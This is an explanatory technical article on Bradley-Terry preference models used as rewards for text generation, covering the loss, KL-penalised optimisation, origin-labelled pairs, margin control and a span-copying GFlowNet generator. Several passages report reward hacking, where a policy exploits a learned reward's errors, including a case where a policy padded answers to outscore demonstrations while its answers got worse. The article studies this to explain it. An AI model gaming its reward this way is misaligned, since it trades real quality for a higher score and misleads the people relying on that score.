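# Bradley-Terry preference models as learned rewards for text generation, and the role of score centering

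## What is a Bradley-Terry preference model, and how does its score become a reward?

A Bradley-Terry preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a text and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of texts for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, until the preferred text tends to score higher. Many people call it a reward model because its main use is to supply the reward for training a second network to write text. The training determines only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so many systems add a penalty, called score centering, that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

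A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, such as a question or the opening of a story, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It draws one at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. In reinforcement learning, such a generator is called a policy, and a text drawn from it is a policy sample. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, and training on a reward shifts probability towards samples with higher rewards.

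For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by checking whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Nobody has a program like that for judging whether a summary is clear or a story is coherent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces RLHF to such problems, where people struggle to write down what they want. People can still compare texts, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A pair may consist of two policy samples, with a person choosing between them, or of a human-written text and a policy sample.

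### The 1952 model

The statistics are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his interest came from sensory testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire quickly. One of the original examples has two judges comparing roast pork from hogs on three different diets. The model gives each item a positive "worth" w and sets

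P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula in the late 1920s, for chess.

In a taste test that Bradley analyses, four variants of one product get fitted worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons; the model predicts a win rate of 0.83, or about 116 wins. Nobody in the test compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but the model still predicts that variant 3 would win with probability 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62.

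The model makes a strong assumption, that one number per item is enough. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, show that this amounts to requiring the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. So the model cannot represent preferences in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Bradley found that the model usually fitted food data well. Where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which swayed the judges whenever that item came up. Texts differ in many characteristics at once, which is a reason for some caution about applying the model to text as well as food.

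Writing each worth as the exponential of a score s gives the form that neural networks use:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))) = σ(s(A) − s(B)).

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by e^s(A). The sigmoid function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Scores can now take any value, positive or negative, and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

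### The loss and its gradient

To fit the scores, one looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product of sigmoids. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. Call the preferred text y⁺, the rejected text y⁻ and the prompt x. The margin m and the loss L for one pair are then

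m = s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)

L = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m).

The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the chain rule gives

dL/dm = −(1 − σ(m)).

The margin rises one for one with the preferred score and falls one for one with the rejected score. The derivative of the loss is therefore −(1 − σ(m)) for the preferred score and +(1 − σ(m)) for the rejected one: two pushes of equal size in opposite directions. For the network's parameters θ the gradient is

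∇L = −(1 − σ(m)) · (∇s(x, y⁺) − ∇s(x, y⁻)).

If the preferred text in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected text scores 0.2, the margin m is 1. The predicted probability that the preferred text wins is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. The weight 1 − σ(m) is 0.269. If we could adjust the two scores directly, a gradient step of size 0.1 would move them to 1.227 and 0.173, widening the margin to 1.054. In a real network, the step changes shared parameters, so the two scores generally move by different amounts and the scores of other texts change too.

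| Margin | Predicted win probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order produce the largest gradients, while pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin produce almost no gradient. *Think, then Score* (2026) contrasts this with judges that write their score as a token. Penalising a wrong token doesn't show whether the right score was higher or lower, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient always raises the preferred text's score relative to the other's.

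The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so if one text wins every comparison with another, widening the margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin is best. Bradley saw this in small taste tests. When two items always beat the other two, the estimated worth of the losers goes to zero, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, makes the related point that gradients of this cross-entropy type can drive a network's outputs to extreme values and make it overconfident.

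Disagreement among judges stops the margin from growing. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.7, at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising the loss is equivalent to bringing the model's win probabilities as close as possible to the observed win rates. The size of a margin therefore reflects how lopsided a preference is mainly when the labels contain some disagreement. Without disagreement, it also reflects how long the model was trained.

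### A language model with one number as output

The usual preference model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced. An ordinary language model turns the prompt and text into a vector of numbers at each token, the hidden state, and a final layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. The developer removes the final layer and puts in a linear map from the hidden state h to a single number:

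s(x, y) = w · h + b.

The vector h comes from the last token, usually the end marker. A left-to-right model computes each hidden state from the tokens up to that point, so only the last one can depend on the whole text. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In each training step, the network scores both texts of a pair separately, and the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the constant b cancels. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data, since more passes lead to overfitting.

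The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its preference model had 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass. The team therefore kept all pairs from a prompt together in one batch element.

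The resulting models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so their judgements are noisy, and a score learned from them is noisy too.

### From score to reward

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n samples from the policy for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of output texts, and the standard measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over texts from the new process, of the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on this divergence for best-of-n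 of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64. Each answer takes n generations, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n is a gentle but compute-intensive form of optimisation.

Reinforcement learning pays the cost once, in training. The reward r(x, y) is the score or some function of it. Maximising it alone would let the policy wander anywhere, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting policy, the model as it was before reward training. With p for the policy and p₀ for the starting policy, training maximises

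average of r(x, y) over policy samples − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy near the texts on which the preference model is accurate, and it preserves variety, which would otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term as an average over policy samples, divide everything by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

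log( p(y|x) / (p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)) ).

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all texts. Let Z(x) be its sum. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) turns the average into a KL divergence, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

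p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each text's probability under the starting policy by an exponential of its reward. Suppose that only two texts were possible, equally likely at the start, with rewards 1.2 and 0.2. With β = 1, the text with the higher reward ends up with probability 0.731, which equals its predicted win rate. With β = 0.5 it gets 0.881, and with β = 0.1 it gets 0.99995. A small β turns a modest difference in score into near-certainty, whether or not the difference was real. Adding a constant to both rewards would not change these probabilities.

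Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by rearranging the formula to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model. Other methods approach the optimum by sampling. The policy generates some texts, the preference model scores them, and an update makes each text more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the expected score. The main algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score.

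Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns it. A further network, the value function, predicts at every token the reward that the finished text will get. In an illustration of Lambert's, a text earns 0.73 in the end while the value estimates climb from 0.45 early on to 0.73 at the last token; the early token gets an advantage of 0.28 and the last one gets none. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, relative to the policy that generated the text, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The KL penalty usually goes straight into the reward, in the form that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives:

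reward = s(x, y) − β · (log p(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)).

Before training InstructGPT with PPO, the team shifted the preference model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, and they initialized the value function from the preference model. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of the same-size GPT-3 85% of the time, though part of that gain came from the supervised training before PPO.

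Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the value function and saves the memory it takes up. It draws a group of samples for one prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage of sample i = (reward i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Four samples with rewards 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. If the gaps were ten times smaller, with rewards of 0.48, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.32, the advantages would be the same. Lambert reports a proposal to leave out the division for this reason, as it gives extra weight to prompts on which the samples hardly differ. He also sees a drawback to leaving it out, because a prompt on which only one or two samples succeed may be the one most worth learning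 from. With a learned score, tiny gaps between samples may also be just error in the preference model, and the division makes the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the learned reward by exploiting its errors, without improving the text in the intended way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training makes this more likely because the preference model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while the policy's texts become less like the ones compared.

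## What does the model learn when human text is always preferred to policy samples?

Developers can label training pairs in two ways. In a judged pair, a person reads both texts and picks the better one, so a policy sample can be preferred. An origin-labelled pair consists of a human reference and a policy sample, and the human reference is always labelled as preferred, without anyone having to read the two texts. The loss has the same form in both cases, but the resulting scores mean different things.

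*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human comparisons between pairs of summaries to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. Paid labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries from the current policy, the starting policy, several baselines and the post's own author, whose summary served as the human reference. Policy samples often won. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the learned reward beat the human references 61% of the time, while a policy ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, beat them 43% of the time. Labelers gave the top score of 7 to summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on the reward 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human references.

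If the team had labelled pairs by origin, the labels would have contradicted the labelers in 61% of the pairs that involved the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the source of the rejected texts determines which distinctions a preference model can learn. When pairs are labelled by origin, the model learns to distinguish human texts from policy samples. Any feature that is more common in the human texts raises the score, whether it is a well-chosen example, a typo or a grumpy aside. The score therefore reflects how human-written a text looks, which matches quality only to the extent that people write better than the policy.

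Resemblance to reference text sometimes does coincide with quality. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a judge to tell reference answers from a generator's own answers, and used the judge's output as the generator's only reward. In one task, multiplying two four-digit numbers, every reference was the correct product, so only correct answers could match the references. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, repeatedly retrained as the generator changed, the generator reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% when trained on an exact correctness check. A summary or a story has no single right version, so resemblance to the references is a much weaker guide to its quality.

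### The ideal score is a density ratio

For origin-labelled pairs, we can work out exactly which score minimises the loss. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that a human writes text y and q(y) the probability that the policy generates it. We assume for now that the number of possible texts is finite and that both sources can produce all of them.

Take two texts a and b, and let d = s(a) − s(b). A pair with a as the human reference and b as the policy sample turns up with probability p(a)q(b). The reverse pair turns up with probability p(b)q(a). Together they contribute

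p(a)q(b) · log(1 + e^−d) + p(b)q(a) · log(1 + e^d)

to the average loss. As with any two texts on which the labels disagree, the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals the win rate, here the fraction of these pairs in which a is the human text:

σ(d) = p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)).

Turning the probability into odds and taking the logarithm gives

d = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)).

One score satisfies this condition for every two texts at once:

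s(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c.

Each contribution is convex in d and has a single lowest point, so only one set of differences minimizes the total. The constant c is the offset, which can take any value and can differ between prompts. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, with texts from a stronger "teacher" model in place of human texts.

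Suppose only two texts are possible, A and B. Humans write them with probabilities p = (0.8, 0.2), and the policy generates them with probabilities q = (0.5, 0.5). Half of all pairs then contain two copies of the same text, and their margin is always zero. In 40% of pairs the human wrote A and the policy generated B, and in 10% the human wrote B and the policy generated A. So A wins 80% of the pairs that contain both texts, and the ideal difference between the rewards of A and B is log 4, or 1.386. The formula gives the same difference, since log(0.8/0.5) is 0.470 and log(0.2/0.5) is −0.916.

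The ideal score depends on the ratio of how often humans and the policy produce a text, not on the text's quality. Suppose humans and the policy each produce a particular excellent summary once in a thousand attempts. Its ideal score is log 1 + c, or c. A sloppy summary that humans write twice in a thousand attempts and the policy writes once in ten thousand scores log 20 + c, which is 3.0 higher.

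The score also depends on the policy that supplies the rejected texts. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher produces two kinds of answer with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the current student with (0.2, 0.8). The ideal gap between the scores of the two kinds is log 16, or 2.77. If half of the rejected answers come instead from earlier students that produced each kind equally often, the overall probabilities for rejected answers become (0.35, 0.65) and the gap shrinks to 2.01, even though the teacher's answers are the same.

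### Two earlier versions of the same loss

Statisticians had met this problem before, while fitting models whose probabilities require a sum over too many possible outcomes, like the sum Z(x) in the KL-penalised optimum. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the sum by training the model to tell real data from noise, which comes from a known distribution. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse the case in which the outcome depends on an input, such as the next word given the preceding ones. In their ranking variant, the true outcome y₀ competes with K noise samples, and training maximises the logarithm of

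e^t(y₀) / (e^t(y₀) + e^t(y₁) + … + e^t(y_K)),

where t(y) is the model's score for y minus the log-probability of y under the noise. With a single noise sample, this fraction equals σ(t(y₀) − t(y₁)), and the objective is the Bradley-Terry loss with the true outcome always preferred.

In noise-contrastive estimation, the model's score estimates log p(y), the log-probability that a human writes text y, up to a constant. The known noise probability q(y) enters as a separate term. A preference model has no separate noise term, so its score estimates the log ratio log(p(y)/q(y)), also up to a constant. Here q is the policy, a language model that can compute the probability of any given text, so one could add log q(y) to an ideal preference score to recover log p(y) plus a constant.

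Ma and Collins prove that the ranking variant recovers the correct probabilities from unlimited data for any number K of policy samples per human reference, so one sample is enough in principle. More samples make better use of limited data, and as K grows the estimates approach the precision of maximum likelihood.

The same loss also appears in work on images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while a generator learns to fool it. The original discriminator classifies one image at a time. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed comparing a real image with a generated one instead. The discriminator's loss is then −log σ(C(real) − C(generated)), where C is the network's raw output. This is the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs labelled by origin. She interprets the sigmoid as the probability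 that the real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one.

A GAN's generator learns from gradients that flow back through the discriminator and the generated image. Text consists of discrete tokens, and gradients can't flow back through the sampling of a token, so the policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.

### Pairwise and pointwise discriminators

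The classifier in an ordinary GAN is pointwise: it judges each text or image on its own. Its cross-entropy loss for one human text and one policy sample is

−log σ(s(human text)) − log(1 − σ(s(policy sample))).

A given text y contributes p(y) · log(1 + e^−s) + q(y) · log(1 + e^s) on average. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(s) = p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)), and therefore

s(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)).

This is the ideal pairwise score without the arbitrary constant. In the two-text example, the pointwise scores must be 0.470 and −0.916, while the pairwise scores can be these values with any number added, as long as it is the same number for both. For every prompt, a pointwise score of zero means that the text is equally likely to come from either source.

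That extra information makes the pointwise task harder. For every prompt, the average of e^s over policy samples must equal 1, because q(y) · p(y)/q(y) sums to 1 over all texts. In the example, 0.5 · 1.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 1. The network has to get this level right for each prompt separately, and if it cannot, the error also affects the score differences between texts.

Ma and Collins construct a small case in which this happens, with two inputs and two possible outputs. For the first input, the outputs have true probabilities 1/4 and 3/4; for the second, both have probability 1/2. The model has only two adjustable scores, one for the first output given the first input and one shared by the other three combinations. It can represent the true probabilities, but only if the normalising sums are 4 for the first input and 6 for the second. The pointwise variant uses one constant for both sums, so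 even with unlimited data it converges to odds of 3 to 7 for the first input, a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. The ranking variant recovers the true odds of 1 to 3.

A large neural network is far more flexible than a model with two parameters. When Ma and Collins trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, the pointwise objective often did better than the ranking one. With 1,600 noise samples, the smallest network reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 104.8 with the pointwise objective and 110.6 with the ranking one, while the largest reached 75.9 and 77.5. Ma and Collins take this as a sign that the networks could learn the normalising sums. When they added a penalty that pushed those sums towards 1, the ranking results improved to 105.4 and 75.0. The theoretical advantage of pairwise training may therefore matter little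 for networks as flexible as today's preference models.

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues for the pairwise loss on different grounds. In the pointwise loss, the gradient from a real item has weight 1 − σ(s), which vanishes as the item's score s rises. If the generator then learns to produce items that also score high, only those items still produce a gradient, and the discriminator stops learning what real data look like. In the pairwise loss, both items have the same weight, 1 − σ(m), so the real item's gradient can't vanish while the generated item's remains. Her pairwise GANs trained more stably and produced better images, but she did not test them on text.

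Bou and colleagues chose a pointwise judge for text and used its probability σ(s), which stays between 0 and 1, as the reward instead of the unbounded score s, because this made training more stable. A pairwise model cannot provide that probability unless something else fixes the offset of its scores.

### Overshooting the human distribution

Suppose now that the preference model has learned the ideal score and that q, the policy that supplied the rejected texts, is also the starting policy. Putting r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c into the KL-penalised optimum gives

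q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z = q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^(1/β) · e^(c/β) / Z.

The offset c cancels, as any constant added to the rewards does, and what remains is proportional to

p(y)^(1/β) · q(y)^(1 − 1/β).

When β = 1, the factor q cancels and the optimal policy is p, the human distribution. A larger β leaves the policy between q and p, and a smaller β moves it past p.

In the two-text example with β = 0.5, the formula becomes p²/q. That gives 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 for A and 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 for B. Dividing by their sum, 1.36, gives probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06.

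| KL weight β | Odds of A over B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 (human distribution) | 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | about a million | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

On the log-odds scale, the optimal policy lies 1/β times as far from the starting policy as human writing does, in the same direction. If humans open a story with dialogue 80% of the time and the starting policy does so 50% of the time, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 does so 94% of the time. It exaggerates the habits of human writers even when the learned score is perfect.

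In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used the exact case, β = 1, for image generation. They trained a pointwise discriminator to separate training images from a generator's own and used its raw output as the reward. For one generator, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 9.38 to 2.62. The images also scored higher under preference models trained on human judgements, although the training had not used these models. Rewarding resemblance to the data improved quality here, presumably because the original generators' faults, such as malformed objects, don't appear in real photographs. The discriminator took only features from a separate pretrained network as input, because otherwise it might have separated the images by irrelevant artefacts.

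Weights for text are usually far below 1; Ma and colleagues used 0.001. The formula does not apply directly to their system, because GRPO rescales the rewards and they kept retraining the discriminator on new samples. But with a frozen preference model and a weight that low, the optimum would put nearly all the probability on the text with the highest ratio, and only the limited length of training would keep the policy from reaching it.

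The optimum changes again if the rejected texts come from a distribution q that differs from the starting policy q₀. With β = 1, the optimum is proportional to p · q₀/q, where p is the teacher's distribution. In the example by Ma and colleagues with two kinds of answer, if the starting policy is (0.2, 0.8) and the rejected texts are distributed as (0.35, 0.65), the optimal policy produces the teacher's favourite kind with probability 0.65, short of the teacher's 0.80. Old or mixed samples can therefore make the policy undershoot the teacher even at β = 1, which would otherwise be exactly right.

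A learned score only estimates the ratio, and the estimate is worst where training texts are scarce. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem for a related reward, the log-ratio between a teacher and a reference model. When the KL penalty is too weak, the policy drifts to texts to which both models assign very low probability, where the ratio is mostly noise. The best KL penalty weight varied between model pairs, and a higher reward did not reliably mean better results.

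Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, observed a severe case. Their demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than people and averaged 532 tokens. Their pointwise discriminator used eight features of each answer, including length, and scored longer answers higher. When they froze it and trained a policy on its output, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, policy samples outscored the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons. Yet the policy's answers beat the original model's only 58.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the supervised model from which training had started. Both problems probably contributed to this drop, since the policy went past the demonstrations and reached lengths at which the discriminator had little data.

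### When the two sources do not overlap

The derivation assumed that each source can produce every text. p/q is infinite for any text that humans write and the policy never generates. If the sources share no texts, the human reference wins every pair and no finite scores minimise the loss, as with the products that always won in Bradley's taste tests. If a scoring function ranks every pair correctly, multiplying its scores by 10 widens every margin and brings the loss closer to zero, but the loss never reaches zero.

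A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the ratio stays finite, but it can be enormous. If each token of a 200-token text is 10% more likely under the human distribution than under the policy, the whole text is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times more likely, and the log-ratio is 19. A finite training set makes the problem worse because each long text typically appears only once, as either a reference or a sample, so no reversed pair contradicts the label. A network large enough to memorise the texts can then separate them perfectly even when the two distributions are identical.

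Modern networks can also distinguish human from generated text on examples they have not seen. Bou and colleagues gave five language-model judges pairs of grant-proposal abstracts, one real and one generated, and asked which was generated. Before the generator had trained against a judge, its abstracts fooled these judges in at most 4% of comparisons, and abstracts from frontier models did no better. At that stage, the generator fooled human experts 44% of the time, and the frontier models fooled them 21% to 37% of the time. A preference model trained on origin labels can therefore reach high accuracy and large margins by using cues that expert readers miss, and those cues need not reflect quality.

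*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the unlimited margins to the standard loss, whose target treats the preferred text as certain to win. If annotators report how much better one text is, developers can set a lower target for close pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing texts that are fairly close in reward, because the log-odds diverge as one text's probability of winning approaches 1. Origin labels don't show how close two texts are, so developers have to limit the margins in other ways.

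The margins grow slowly. If gradient descent could adjust the two scores of a pair directly, the margin m would grow at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). After a while it would increase only with the logarithm of training time, gaining about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in steps. This leaves time for early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out pairs stops falling. If a model ranks 96% of held-out pairs correctly and all its margins are the same size, the held-out loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.96/0.04), or 3.2. Beyond that point, larger margins add more loss on the misranked pairs than they remove on the correctly ranked ones. If the model ranks every held-out pair correctly, the held-out loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so early stopping never ends training.

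How long the preference model trains also affects the policy. The KL-penalised optimum depends only on the reward divided by the KL weight β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Training the preference model for longer can make the policy overshoot further, even if the model's ranking of texts hasn't changed.

Label smoothing replaces certainty with a target slightly below 1. With a smoothing rate ε, the loss for a pair becomes

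−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

The smoothed loss has derivative σ(m) − (1 − ε) with respect to the margin m, so it is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. Where the sources overlap, smoothing shrinks the score differences slightly. In the two-text example, ε = 0.05 lowers the fitted win rate from 0.80 to 0.77 and the gap from 1.39 to 1.21. Without overlap, the loss at ε = 0.05 is lowest when every policy sample for a prompt scores exactly 2.94 below the human reference. A model that fits its training pairs perfectly would therefore score all of those samples equally and provide no training signal for choosing among them.

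Weight decay discourages large margins by adding a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters. In a model with a single weight w, applied to a feature that differs by 1 between the human text and the sample, the margin equals w. Minimising log(1 + e^−w) + (λ/2)w² requires 1 − σ(w) = λw, which gives a margin of about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. A pair whose feature differs by 2 gets twice the margin, whereas smoothing pushes all margins towards one value. Decaying only the last layer may not limit the margins in a deep network, because the earlier layers can enlarge the hidden states instead.

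Limiting the margins still leaves the ranking of policy samples against each other uncertain, and the reward has to supply this ranking. Origin-labelled training never compares two policy samples directly. If the sources overlap, human texts provide an indirect comparison, because people also write some of the sampled texts, and write some more often than others. Without overlap, the order among samples depends on how the network generalises. Wiliński and colleagues found that their discriminator was better at telling demonstrations from policy samples than at ranking the samples. It scored a random demonstration above a random policy sample 83% of the time for answers addressed to adults and 91% for answers addressed to children. When it picked the best of 16 samples, its choice beat another random sample in only 54% (adults) and 63% (children) of the comparisons that produced a winner,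 and the figure for adults is within the margin of error of 50%. The 16 candidates were also rather alike, which left the discriminator less to choose between.

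## How does one text generator use such a reward?

*Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a text generator whose reward includes a preference score learned from pairs of texts labelled by origin. The generator continues the opening of a Wikipedia article or a legal text. It can add one token at a time, as an ordinary language model does, or copy a span, which is a phrase of two to eight tokens from a document on a similar topic.

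A search system retrieves 1,024 such documents for each opening, and every run of two to eight tokens in them becomes a candidate span. A network initialized from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 encodes the text so far, and another initialized from the text encoder BERT encodes the candidates. At each step the policy chooses a token, a span or the end marker. Copying spans saves steps, so a continuation takes about as long as with an ordinary GPT-2 (1.51 seconds versus 1.48).

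The policy can write "New York" as two tokens or copy it as one span, and a text of eight tokens has 128 possible divisions if every span is available. According to Xue and colleagues, earlier span-copying generators were biased towards particular divisions. Their system divides each training text in several random ways, and its training method accounts for the many divisions that produce the same text.

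### Sampling in proportion to a reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a policy that learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward, so a text with twice the reward should turn up twice as often. Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021 for objects such as molecules, in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. They wanted a varied set of good answers, and ordinary reward maximisation tends to settle on one best answer.

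*Unifying Generative Models with GFlowNets and Beyond* (2022) compares the method to water running through pipes. The water enters at a single source, the empty text, and drains out at the finished texts. The amount reaching each finished text must equal its reward. At every junction, the policy picks a pipe with probability equal to that pipe's share of the outgoing water. *GFlowState* (2026) recounts that Bengio and colleagues proved that if inflow equals outflow at every junction, the policy samples objects in proportion to their reward.

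Suppose that only two finished texts are possible, "New York" with reward 3 and "Boston" with reward 1. Four units of flow leave the source, three for "New York" and one for "Boston". The three units could split evenly, with 1.5 going straight to the span "New York" and 1.5 passing through the token "New" first. The policy then writes "New York" with probability 3/4, and this probability is the same however the three units are split between the two routes.

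Some other methods encourage variety in the routes to a text rather than in the texts themselves. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that rewarding a policy for varied sequences of steps favours end points with many routes. If each route had a probability proportional to the reward at its end, the two routes to "New York" would each have weight 3 and the single route to "Boston" would have weight 1, so "New York" would come up 6/7 of the time. In a span-copying generator, this bias would favour texts made of widely available phrases.

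In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) had already used GFlowNets to train token-by-token language models. In one test, they asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. It produced some numbers much more often than others. PPO training with an equal reward for every valid number taught the model to give valid answers but left the distribution highly skewed. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

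Training with a KL penalty preserves the starting policy's relative probabilities for texts with equal rewards, whereas a GFlowNet's target distribution depends only on the reward. If the GFlowNet's output should still resemble ordinary language, the reward must include a term for that.

Hu and colleagues train the policy by comparing points at which the same text could stop. Suppose the reward is 0.02 if the text ends now and 0.01 if it ends after one more token. If the policy stops now with probability 0.4, it should add that token and then stop with probability 0.2, in proportion to the rewards. The loss is the squared logarithm of the factor by which the probabilities miss this proportion, summed over all pairs of stopping points. The condition applies to any text, regardless of its source, so the policy can also learn from stored texts. Xue and colleagues adapt this objective to spans.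 Their first pass uses only divisions of the training texts, and after that about 80% of the training sequences are new samples from the policy.

### The reward

The reward for a text x is

R(x) = exp(a · log p_LM(x) + (1 − a) · log p_PM(x)),

which equals p_LM(x)^a · p_PM(x)^(1−a). Here p_LM(x) is the probability of the text under a separate GPT-2, fine-tuned on the training set, and p_PM(x) = σ(s(x)) is the sigmoid of the preference score. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The implementation appendix lists the learning rate and many other settings but no value for a, so the examples below use 0.5.

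If two texts are equally probable under the language model and have preference scores of 2 and −1, their values of p_PM are 0.881 and 0.269, and the first text's reward is 1.81 times the second's. The policy should therefore produce the first text 1.81 times as often. With the raw score as reward and a KL weight β of 1, the ratio would be e³, or about 20. Because the sigmoid flattens at high scores, raising a score from 3 to 10 increases p_PM by 5% and the reward by only 2.5%.

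The language-model term, p_LM, can easily outweigh a difference in p_PM like the factor of 3.3 in the example. If p_LM is the probability of the whole text, with no correction for length, making each token of a 100-token text 5% more probable makes p_LM about 130 times higher.

Adding a constant to every score would change the ratios between these rewards, so this generator needs something like score centering to set the offset.

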